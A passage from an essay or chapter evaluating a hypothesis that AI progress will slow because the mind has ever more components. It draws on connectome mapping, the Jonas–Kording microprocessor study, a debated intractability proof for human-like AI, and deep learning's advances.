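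In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's narrow aims and its management. A mediator recommended changes, Markram lost control of the project, and its emphasis moved to shared tools. By 2023 it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform (EBRAINS) and computers with brain-inspired chips. It had also developed models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and doctors were testing these models in a clinical trial. It had not simulated a human brain in the sense Markram had promised.

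This was a poor test of the slowdown hypothesis. Many neuroscientists had considered the target unrealistic from the start, so missing it is better evidence that the project promised too much than that the field moves slowly. It is still useful evidence that money and supercomputers could not make up for missing measurements or for the lack of a theory of what the simulated tissue was supposed to do.

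### Maps of the wiring

Since 2013, researchers have closed part of the gap in measurements with connectomes, which are maps of all the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, they cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people then correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading.

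*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the figures below for the worm, the mouse and the human sample. The figures for the female fly come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024), and those for the male fly come from *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* (The New Indian Express).

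| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Coverage | Work or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (1986) | about 300 | about 5,000 | whole nervous system | 15 years; about $16,500 per neuron |
| Female fruit fly (2024) | 139,255 | about 50 million | whole brain | about 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Human temporal cortex (2024) | about 16,000 | about 150 million | less than a millionth of the brain | 104 neurons fully proofread |
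| Mouse visual cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% of the brain | part of a programme of about $100 million |
| Male fruit fly (2026) | about 150,000 | over 300 million | brain and nerve cord | about four years |

The male fly seems to have six times as many synapses as the female, with a similar number of neurons. Most of that difference presumably comes from better detection and different counting rules, and only a little from biology.

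The roundworm is the strongest evidence for Plebe and Perconti's argument. Its wiring diagram is forty years old, and volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to build a complete simulation of the animal since 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation can perform basic locomotion, but that learning and navigation by smell or temperature remain future goals. Another model, BAAIWorm, reproduces simple sensory responses and a realistic zigzag crawl.

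In 2023, researchers found one reason for the slow progress. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also communicate through molecules that they release outside the synapses. Biologists have now identified 461 pairings between such molecules (neuropeptides) and their receptors. Even in an animal with 300 neurons, completing the wiring diagram exposed the need for a second map, of chemical signals. This is the branching that Plebe and Perconti describe.

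Research on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of nearly the whole fly brain from the connectome. They treated every neuron as the same simple unit that fires when its input passes a threshold, and they set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond, including those that extend the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of its predictions. The model also worked for a circuit that controls how the fly grooms its antennae. But it leaves out hunger, learning and chemical signalling outside the synapses, so it can't predict when a fly will ignore sugar.

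Others have connected the fly's wiring to simulated bodies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the controller of a virtual fly. But engineers can train networks of many designs to walk, so walking alone is weak evidence that the real wiring matters. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) is a stricter test because it leaves out the training. The results so far look mixed. *The cyborg fly* (2026) found, according to its subtitle, that reflexes survive "engineered actuators" but that coordination "needs stand-ins".

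The mouse map came out of MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency that aimed to learn how the cortex computes and use its methods to improve machine learning. Before mapping the tissue, researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. This allowed them to compare wiring and activity in the same animal, which is very rare. They found that neurons with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict. A model they trained on the recordings, not the wiring, can also predict how the neurons respond to new videos. But nobody has yet derived a general learning method from the wiring.

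The human sample supports much less because it shows the shapes and contacts of cells in a piece of one woman's cortex but includes no record of what those cells did.

### Why complete data can leave a system unexplained

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves compared the brain with a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* took up the analogy at the time. Experience with connectomes has mostly supported their argument, but has not settled whether researchers merely lack other data, such as recordings of brain activity.

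Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that people already understood completely. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors, and they could record every transistor at any moment and remove any of them. No neuroscientist has ever had data this good about a brain. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

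They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 disabled only one or two of the games. The chip has no parts for particular games. A transistor whose removal disables only Donkey Kong contributes to some basic operation, such as addition, on which that game happens to depend, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

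Jonas and Kording also analysed the wiring, looked for transistors whose activity followed the screen's brightness, and measured correlations and rhythms. They found plenty of structure, some of which resembled published findings about brains. None of it led them to describe the chip as an engineer would, in terms of a clock, registers that hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic.

A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. It has far fewer kinds of parts and tolerates damage much less, so removing single transistors is a harsher test than removing single neurons. Starting a game is also a crude behaviour. But these differences don't affect the main result, that the methods failed even though no data were missing.

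Jonas and Kording's methods lacked a good hypothesis about what the chip was doing, and work on the fly shows how much such a hypothesis can add. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues knew how the neurons in the fly's motion-vision system connect, but not the electrical properties of the individual cells. They assumed that the system's job is to detect motion, and adjusted the unknown properties until a network with the real wiring detected motion well. The network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used to adjust it.

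This comes close to the standard that Hodgkin and Huxley set. But it depended on already knowing what the circuit does, which is much easier near the eye than deep in the human cortex. Plebe and Perconti raised the same worry, writing that even the fastest hardware for simulating neural circuits would be useless without clear ideas of what the circuits should compute.

### The pace of measurement and the pace of explanation

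Measurement has clearly sped up. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the flow of data from recordings of neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. AI is responsible for much of this. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly map, recalls that when he was a student in the 1970s, the worm team gave up on its computer and traced neurons by hand with coloured markers.

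Complete maps of large brains are still far off. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain of about 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion and a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, even if the larger neurons of mammals were no more expensive to trace. The number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years between the worm and the female fly. At that rate, a mouse brain would be mapped in the 2060s and a human brain early in the next century. This trend is weak because it rests on two data points, and it may well be too pessimistic because most of the improvement is recent. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a simulation based on a primate connectome on a ten-year horizon.

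Recordings of brain activity will probably lag behind the maps, because a preserved brain can be imaged over years, while activity has to be recorded in a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet captures single impulses from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. They expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult.

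The pace of explanation is much harder to judge, because it has no agreed unit. Predicting activity is one candidate, but a model can predict activity without explaining it. One model of the worm, trained only on recordings, forecasts neural activity for up to about 20 seconds but does not explain how the worm works. A model of the zebrafish brain, trained on about 70,000 neurons in a single larva, does best over short horizons, and training it first on two other fish did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard tests as one of the field's main problems, so AI Impacts' 2015 complaint still applies.

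In the cases examined, researchers have come to understand the brain slowly and unevenly. They have done well with circuits close to the senses and muscles, where they can guess what the circuit is for. Elsewhere, new data have often lengthened the list of things that might matter. Nobody knows which of these, including neuropeptides, supporting cells and particular proteins, a faithful model would need. This uncertainty also affects the slowdown model, whose long-run result depends on how important the components discovered late are.

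The evidence supports Plebe and Perconti's view that early successes made the brain look simpler than it is, but it doesn't show that progress in explaining the brain is slowing. Shiu's model of the fly appeared in the same year as the finished map it used, whereas there was no comparable model of the worm for decades after it was mapped. The slow pace may also be partly due to a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields.

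## How the meaning of intelligence widened

The list of components for a human-like mind grows both as researchers discover more about the brain and as the idea of intelligence widens. Plebe and Perconti think that because of this widening, knowledge about intelligence no longer builds towards a single goal.

### Galileo's plane and the zoom lens

In their account, an idealisation changed. The philosopher Michael Weisberg defines idealisation as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". Their example is Galileo. Aristotle thought that a body moves horizontally at a steady speed only while a force keeps acting on it, which is roughly how a cart behaves. Galileo imagined a perfectly round, smooth ball on a perfectly flat slope, with no friction and no air. No such slope exists, but leaving out friction made the problem simple enough to calculate how the ball's speed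 increases.

Plebe and Perconti describe scientists as zooming in when they take more features of an object into account and zooming out when they ignore more. Scientists sometimes zoom in because society presses them to explain a feature they had ignored, or because their own research shows that it matters.

AI began by studying intelligence in little detail, and while researchers kept to arithmetic and similar abilities, each result built on the last. Plebe and Perconti argue that this works only while the level of detail stays the same. Once scientists want to explain many more features of intelligence, they argue, knowledge broadens instead of building on earlier results. The singularity hypothesis assumes that findings in AI accumulate, so they think this wider view of intelligence undermines it.

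Galileo's own case suggests otherwise. Without friction, a block accelerates down a slope of angle θ at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. With friction, the acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ depends on the two surfaces. Physicists who studied friction kept the old term and subtracted a new one, so they lost nothing they had already learned.

Zooming in on one part of a phenomenon stops knowledge from accumulating only if the neglected features change how that part works. If emotion and social understanding are like friction, which physicists can leave out at first and add later, then a machine that reasons well already has part of a mind, and engineers can add the rest. But if reasoning depends on them throughout, much of the early work may need redoing. Plebe and Perconti remark that a scientist has to hope the ignored features aren't crucial, but their argument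 requires that these features were crucial to intelligence.

### What researchers added

The psychologist Howard Gardner argued that there are many kinds of intelligence, including numerical, linguistic, spatial and bodily ones. Others have proposed emotional and social intelligence. Some of this only changes the vocabulary. People could dance long before anyone called it intelligence, and the new label did not make dancing harder to reproduce in a machine. Psychologists have also known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so these intelligences may be less separate than Gardner's list suggests.

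Other additions came from research that led to unexpected topics. Plebe and Perconti give the example of metaphor, which proved difficult to model on computers. Attempts to model it might also show how metaphorical ordinary thought and language are, and this drew attention to the metaphors and frames that people use in politics.

The meaning of intelligence widened further to include moral judgement, as Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, among others, investigated whether a machine could weigh alternatives and resolve ethical dilemmas. This raises the questions of what makes a moral judgement correct and how far the answer depends on the social setting. Data on human behaviour can't settle these questions, because moral norms concern what people ought to do. Plebe and Perconti worry that experimental science has no good way to handle such norms.

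Accounting for the body and other people requires a bigger change in the idealisation. Classical cognitive science often treated the mind as a set of skills inside one individual, an approach called methodological solipsism. Plebe and Perconti think the singularity hypothesis shares this picture, since on that hypothesis designers can gradually amplify skills until they exceed human ones. They challenge the picture by citing philosophers who hold that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the head, and theorists of embodied cognition, who hold that the way a body acts in its environment determines what its mind contains. They also cite research on how people interpret one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and wishes.

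### Which of these abilities a singularity needs

A longer list of abilities delays superintelligence only if superintelligence, or the research that leads to it, requires the added abilities. The answers in this table are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Ability | Does human-like AI need it? | Does AI research need it? | Does superintelligence need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Yes | Probably not, though something has to set priorities | It has to understand emotion in others, but perhaps not have any |
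| Metaphor and analogy | Yes | Probably, to form new ideas | Yes |
| Moral judgement | Yes | Not to get results, though people may not trust a system without it | It has to understand moral arguments, but not act on them |
| Bodily skill | Yes | Hardly at all when experiments run on computers | Mostly not, since the definition concerns intellectual fields |
| Social understanding | Yes | Some, to work out what people want | Yes |

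Human-like AI needs everything on the list, more or less by definition. Superintelligence needs much of it, because Bostrom's definition includes social skills and general wisdom. AI research, the ability on which the feedback loop depends, seems to need the least. A machine could therefore start the loop while lacking much of what scientists have added to the idea of intelligence.

A more basic objection is that a changed target is not a slowdown in capability. Calculating machines, for example, didn't get slower when psychologists began to study emotion.

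Plebe and Perconti would deny that the target changed. They write that the true aim of AI was always the mind as a whole, and that researchers singled out intelligence because they believed it was the mind's crucial property. This history is only half right. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that the field had two goals, getting computers to do smart things so that people don't have to and simulating people to find out how they work. Simulating people may well require the whole mind, but the singularity argument depends only on machines that do smart things, including designing better machines.

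### Whether intelligence works on its own

Plebe and Perconti could better reply that the abilities the table separates may not be separable. Perhaps nobody can build a good artificial researcher without the social and bodily abilities that accompany research in people. If so, the original target always required those abilities, and this became clear as the meaning of intelligence widened.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, "Elliot", who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion, got stuck on trivial choices and made disastrous decisions about work and money. Damasio concluded that people need emotion to decide well. This single case supports his conclusion but can't establish it, since the damage may have harmed emotion and decision-making separately. It does show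 that a person can score well on intelligence tests and still have very poor practical judgement.

Experiments in realistic settings support the same conclusion. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reviews studies in which vision, learning and memory changed when researchers made the tasks more like everyday life. In one study, people faced a trolley problem, a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and judged it very differently in virtual reality than in writing. A model of only the written answers would have covered something narrower than moral judgement. The review argues that a general theory of cognition requires more natural experiments, which is close to what Plebe and Perconti mean by zooming in.

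All of this evidence concerns human minds. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, a chapter of the same volume as the slowdown hypothesis, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) warn against generalising from them. They understand intelligence in terms of achieving goals, and argue that human minds occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds and that a superintelligence need not share most of their properties, in architecture or goals. On this view, emotion may guide people's decisions because evolution built human reasoning on top of an older emotional system, while a machine could set its priorities in some other way.

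Yampolskiy and Fox mainly wanted to stop people from assuming that a powerful AI would think and want as humans do, but their point applies equally to how hard general intelligence is to build. Abilities may depend on one another in humans without doing so in every general intelligence. Still, a large space of possible minds is no evidence that engineers can easily find a good one in it. In 2012 humans were the only known example of general intelligence, and researchers would have to build machines to find out whether they could have some of these abilities without the others.

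### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues make a much stronger claim than Plebe and Perconti. They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys".

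They think the human mind is so hard to reproduce because its abilities are general. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and years later use the scene in a novel. So they mean intelligence in roughly the widened sense, which includes human behaviour in any situation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build such a system by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution, D, of situations paired with behaviours that humans might show in them. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some program does behave as people do. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies:

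Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of those that a human might show in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks at random. The number n is the length of the situation's description in bits. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but not faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The program therefore only has to be human-like somewhat more often than chance. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with non-negligible probability.

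"Intractable" means that no method can do this in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The second method would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years, but only about a second for n = 60. An intractable problem can therefore be solvable in principle, and its small cases can be easy.

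The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone has a source of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. The argument then goes as follows:

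1. Suppose there were a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Give that method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it doesn't, there is none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no fast method for Ingenia's task.

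Like most such results, it depends on the assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution. This assumption is related to P ≠ NP and is widely believed but unproven.

Van Rooij and colleagues take the result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Ingenia. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece can't avoid the problem, because if engineers could quickly model every part and join the parts, they would have a fast method for the whole. Plebe and Perconti suspected that the interfaces between components might be harder than the components. If the proof applied to human minds, either the parts or the joining would have to be intractable.

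### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identified a serious gap in the proof within weeks of the proof's publication. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. Step 2 depends on this generality, because the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail completely on those strings, and then there would be no contradiction.

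The proof does show that every learning method has some distribution it can't learn quickly. Computer scientists had known roughly this since the 1980s. For example, a program that sees only the inputs and outputs of a good cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data irreversibly, shouldn't be able to learn to predict the outputs. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly say things other people can understand.

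Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human cognition with the classification of images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these images, though machines have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

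For the same reason, Ingenia's conditions are not easier overall than real ones. The quality of the data helps, but a method that must handle every distribution has a harder task than one that must handle only people.

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. The most direct way would be to define human behaviour mathematically and prove that this distribution is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. One could also argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. But human working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper, and a learner that saw the intermediate steps might find the task much easier. Any repair would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet had a design that suited natural images.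 Nobody knows whether a comparably good design exists for human behaviour as a whole, and the proof doesn't rule one out.

The theorem sets a low bar, which is another reason to doubt that it applies to people. Suppose behaviours are strings of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and a million of them would be human-like in a given situation. Random choice would then succeed about once in 10²⁴ attempts. A chatbot that gave a sensible short answer to one question in a thousand would do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless hold that existing systems miss even this standard, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Success in ordinary situations is some evidence that human behaviour isn't one of the unlearnable distributions, though no finite set of tests can refute a theorem about what happens as n grows.

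Neither side has changed its position much since. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) still cites the 2024 paper for the view that AI systems are decoys that can't reliably approximate human cognition across domains. Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof. He accepts that learning human behaviour may be intractable.

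Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If the mind is physical, then a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. The argument leaves out a possibility Guerzhoy stressed in 2024, that a problem can be hard in general but easy in a particular case. Evolution also didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that Ingenia's method would work. That success does count against the broader conclusion that no method could feasibly make a human-like mind, although evolution had a whole planet and several billion years.

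## How machine learning tested the prediction

Plebe and Perconti also made claims about particular AI systems, which are easier to check than claims about the pace of brain science. They held that IBM's Deep Blue and Watson were not steps towards general intelligence, that no language model had matched one from 1990, and that modelling chips on brain tissue was one of the main ways to build intelligent machines. They were right about Deep Blue and Watson, though partly for the wrong reason. Their claims about language and chips have not held up well.

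### Deep Blue, Watson and SyNAPSE

Deep Blue searched ahead through possible moves and replies, and its special-purpose chips scored the resulting positions. Plebe and Perconti mistakenly describe it as comparing each position with a database of about 700,000 grandmaster games. The database mainly helped it in the opening. But Deep Blue was as narrow as they thought, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) still uses chess programs like it as a prime example of narrow AI.

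Watson, which won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, fits their description better. It first picked out the word in a clue that showed the kind of answer needed, such as "maneuver" in a chess clue whose answer was "castling". It then searched a large stored library that included Wikipedia, generated many candidate answers and ranked them. Plebe and Perconti thought it could hardly have kept up an ordinary conversation. IBM later tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser, with poor results. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its version after spending about $62 million, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

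Plebe and Perconti objected that Deep Blue and Watson were too specialised and that their designers had ignored the brain. Later systems let us consider these objections separately. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by one method, playing against itself. Large language models can answer quiz questions, hold conversations and write programs. Neither AlphaZero nor these models copy the brain in any detail, so specialisation probably made Deep Blue and Watson dead ends.

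The brain-like chips came from SyNAPSE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its goal was a chip with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses per square centimetre. TrueNorth, which IBM presented in 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses on about 4.3 square centimetres, less than 1% of the planned synapse density. It used very little power but couldn't learn, so engineers trained networks on ordinary computers and then transferred them to the chip.

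Plebe soon had doubts of his own. In 2016 he co-wrote a history of such projects, *The Brain in Silicon*, with "skepticism" in its subtitle. Today's leading AI systems train on graphics processors and similar chips, which engineers design for fast arithmetic rather than likeness to the brain. Brain-like chips may still help save energy, but AI has reached its current level without them.

### Language after Elman

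Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network processed sentences one word at a time and was trained to predict the next word. A "context layer" kept a copy of the network's internal state and fed it back in with the following word, which gave the network a short memory. In one experiment, Elman used two- and three-word sentences built from a vocabulary of 29 words. The network came to represent nouns differently from verbs, and words for living things differently from words for objects, although none of the words were labelled.

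Plebe and Perconti wrote that no model had achieved comparable results in the twenty years since, and that minor improvements had required much more complex systems. This was doubtful even in 2012. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a network that learned from ordinary text to represent each word as a list of numbers, and by 2010 descendants of Elman's network were improving speech recognition.

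The claim became untenable after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. Plebe, Perconti and two colleagues explain its advantages in *Making sense of transformer success* (2025). Elman's network loses track of words that are far apart but belong together grammatically, because everything it retains has to pass through the context layer again at every word. A transformer has direct access to all the earlier words. For each word, it uses learned matrices to compute three lists of numbers, called the query (q), the key (k) and the value (v). In the standard version, the result of one attention step is:

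Σ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

The sum covers the current word and all the earlier ones, d is the length of each key, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The better an earlier word's key matches the current word's query, the more that word contributes, even if it is hundreds of words back.

Plebe, Perconti and their colleagues call the recent progress in language processing a "huge leap forward". Most of the models behind it still learn by Elman's task of predicting what comes next. The progress came from a better architecture, far more text and far more computing power, and didn't require a separate research programme for each component of language.

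### How one procedure can train many components

In the slowdown model, researchers discover a component and then start work on it from zero. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, breaks this link between discovery and progress. As *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* explains, designers specify only three things: an objective function, which measures how well the network is doing; a learning rule, which adjusts its connections; and an architecture. For a language model, the objective is to reduce the loss:

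L = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

A token is a word or part of a word, and N is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss L falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. The learning rule changes each connection strength θ by −η ∂L/∂θ, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and η sets its size.

This formula contains no term for grammar, arithmetic or other people's beliefs. But arithmetic helps a model predict the answer to a sum, and keeping track of what a character knows helps it predict the rest of a story. Any ability that makes some of the text easier to predict can therefore improve during training, even if nobody has thought of it as a component.

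The first dramatic demonstration came from computer vision in the same year as the slowdown chapter. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an eight-layer network on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. In that year's ImageNet competition, entrants had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. All five of the network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

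The network learned only from the photographs and their labels, but its first layer developed detectors for edges at particular angles, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in V1. Researchers later showed that the deeper layers of such networks predict activity in higher visual areas, which Plebe and Perconti had listed as separate research fields. So one training run produced rough versions of several components, though not all of them, since a network can't learn to judge motion from still photographs.

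Developers then scaled the method up. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 network. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 470, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2, a smaller model with a similar architecture, could not. Researchers only later traced part of this ability to "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

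Here the ability existed before researchers discovered it, whereas equation 17.3 sets performance on every undiscovered component to 0. In the earlier illustration with 100 components, researchers had found 38 after a century, and the absolute shortfall was 82. If shared training had brought all 100 halfway to the reference, including the 62 undiscovered ones, the absolute shortfall would be 50, and each later discovery would add only 0.5 to the relative shortfall instead of 1.

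Shared training works only for abilities that the training data exercise, and developers still do a lot of piecemeal work afterwards. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by François Chollet and Matthew Watson, compares this work to a game of whack-a-mole. It estimates that over 25,000 people are employed full-time to review language models' failures and write better answers, and warns that a patched prompt will fail again if it is changed slightly. This work looks a lot like branching, though it has not stopped the models from improving overall.

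Computing power may also run short. CSET expected its growth to slow soon because training is expensive and chips are scarce. That would slow AI progress for a reason unrelated to how many components the mind has.

### Whether AI needed neuroscience

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued that neuroscience can suggest new algorithms for AI and show that an existing one is a plausible part of general intelligence. One of their examples is DeepMind's Atari-playing system, which stored its experiences and replayed them while learning, as the hippocampus appears to do in animals.

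In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a research programme called NeuroAI. Its central challenge is an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to act in the world as skilfully as a real one. They argued that these skills took most of evolutionary history to develop, and that human intelligence is built on them.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue's massive search was one of his examples. Sutton agrees with Plebe and Perconti that the contents of the mind are enormously complex, but concludes that researchers should stop trying to build them in and instead create systems that can discover them. If he's right, branching mainly slows researchers who try to assemble a mind piece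 by piece.

The history partly supports each side. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, the type that won in 2012, but that the transformer did not come directly from cognitive science, despite the word "attention". In *Making sense of transformer success*, Plebe, Perconti and their colleagues similarly write that the impressive results did not come, as people had expected, from mimicking what the human body does, and they credit "more elegant mathematics". Their view had changed substantially since 2012.

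Ideas now also flow from AI to brain science. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) describes how quickly psychologists and neuroscientists have used deep learning to build better models. In one line of experiments, researchers gave GPT-2 the stories that people heard in a brain scanner, and could then predict part of the brain activity from the model's internal activity. The predictions improved as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). Training on text alone can apparently make a network's activity partly correlate with the brain's. But two quite different mechanisms could show such a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models work as brains do.

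The strongest remaining argument for neuroscience is probably efficiency. A child hears or reads very roughly 100 million words by adolescence, and Llama 3 needed about 100,000 times as much text. *Lost in Translation* (2024) recommends borrowing several features of the brain, such as sparse activity, specialised modules and learning through interaction, and calls for efficiency constraints like those on living systems. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from few examples, is several different abilities. Learning to drive, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a maths problem might each need a different one. If so, research on the gap between people and models could split into many separate lines of work.

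### The shortfall on a fixed list

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring the shortfall directly. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from statistical patterns in a century of mental test results. Each ability counts for up to 10 percentage points of an AI's score.

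| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

If each ability is one component with a reference performance of 10 points, the shortfall D fell by about 40% in under two and a half years, from 7.3 for GPT-4 to 4.3 for GPT-5. With no branching, that rate corresponds to an improvement time of about four and a half years, compared with 10 and 25 years in Plebe and Perconti's examples.

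However, a fixed list can't show branching, and the shortfall depends on which list is used. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that an older version of the theory treated storage and retrieval as a single factor. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together and used GPT-5's average score of 2 points out of 10, its shortfall would be 3.5 instead of 4.3. They also left out six physical or sensory abilities, including touch, smell and bodily movement. Adding these would presumably have made the shortfall larger.

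The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. The tests require a system to remember, for example, what someone discussed with it yesterday. A language model's connections normally stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from a conversation unless developers add a separate store. Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) describes long inputs and external lookup as ways to "fake persistence", and doubts that a system that cannot retain new information should count as generally intelligent, however well it does on other abilities.

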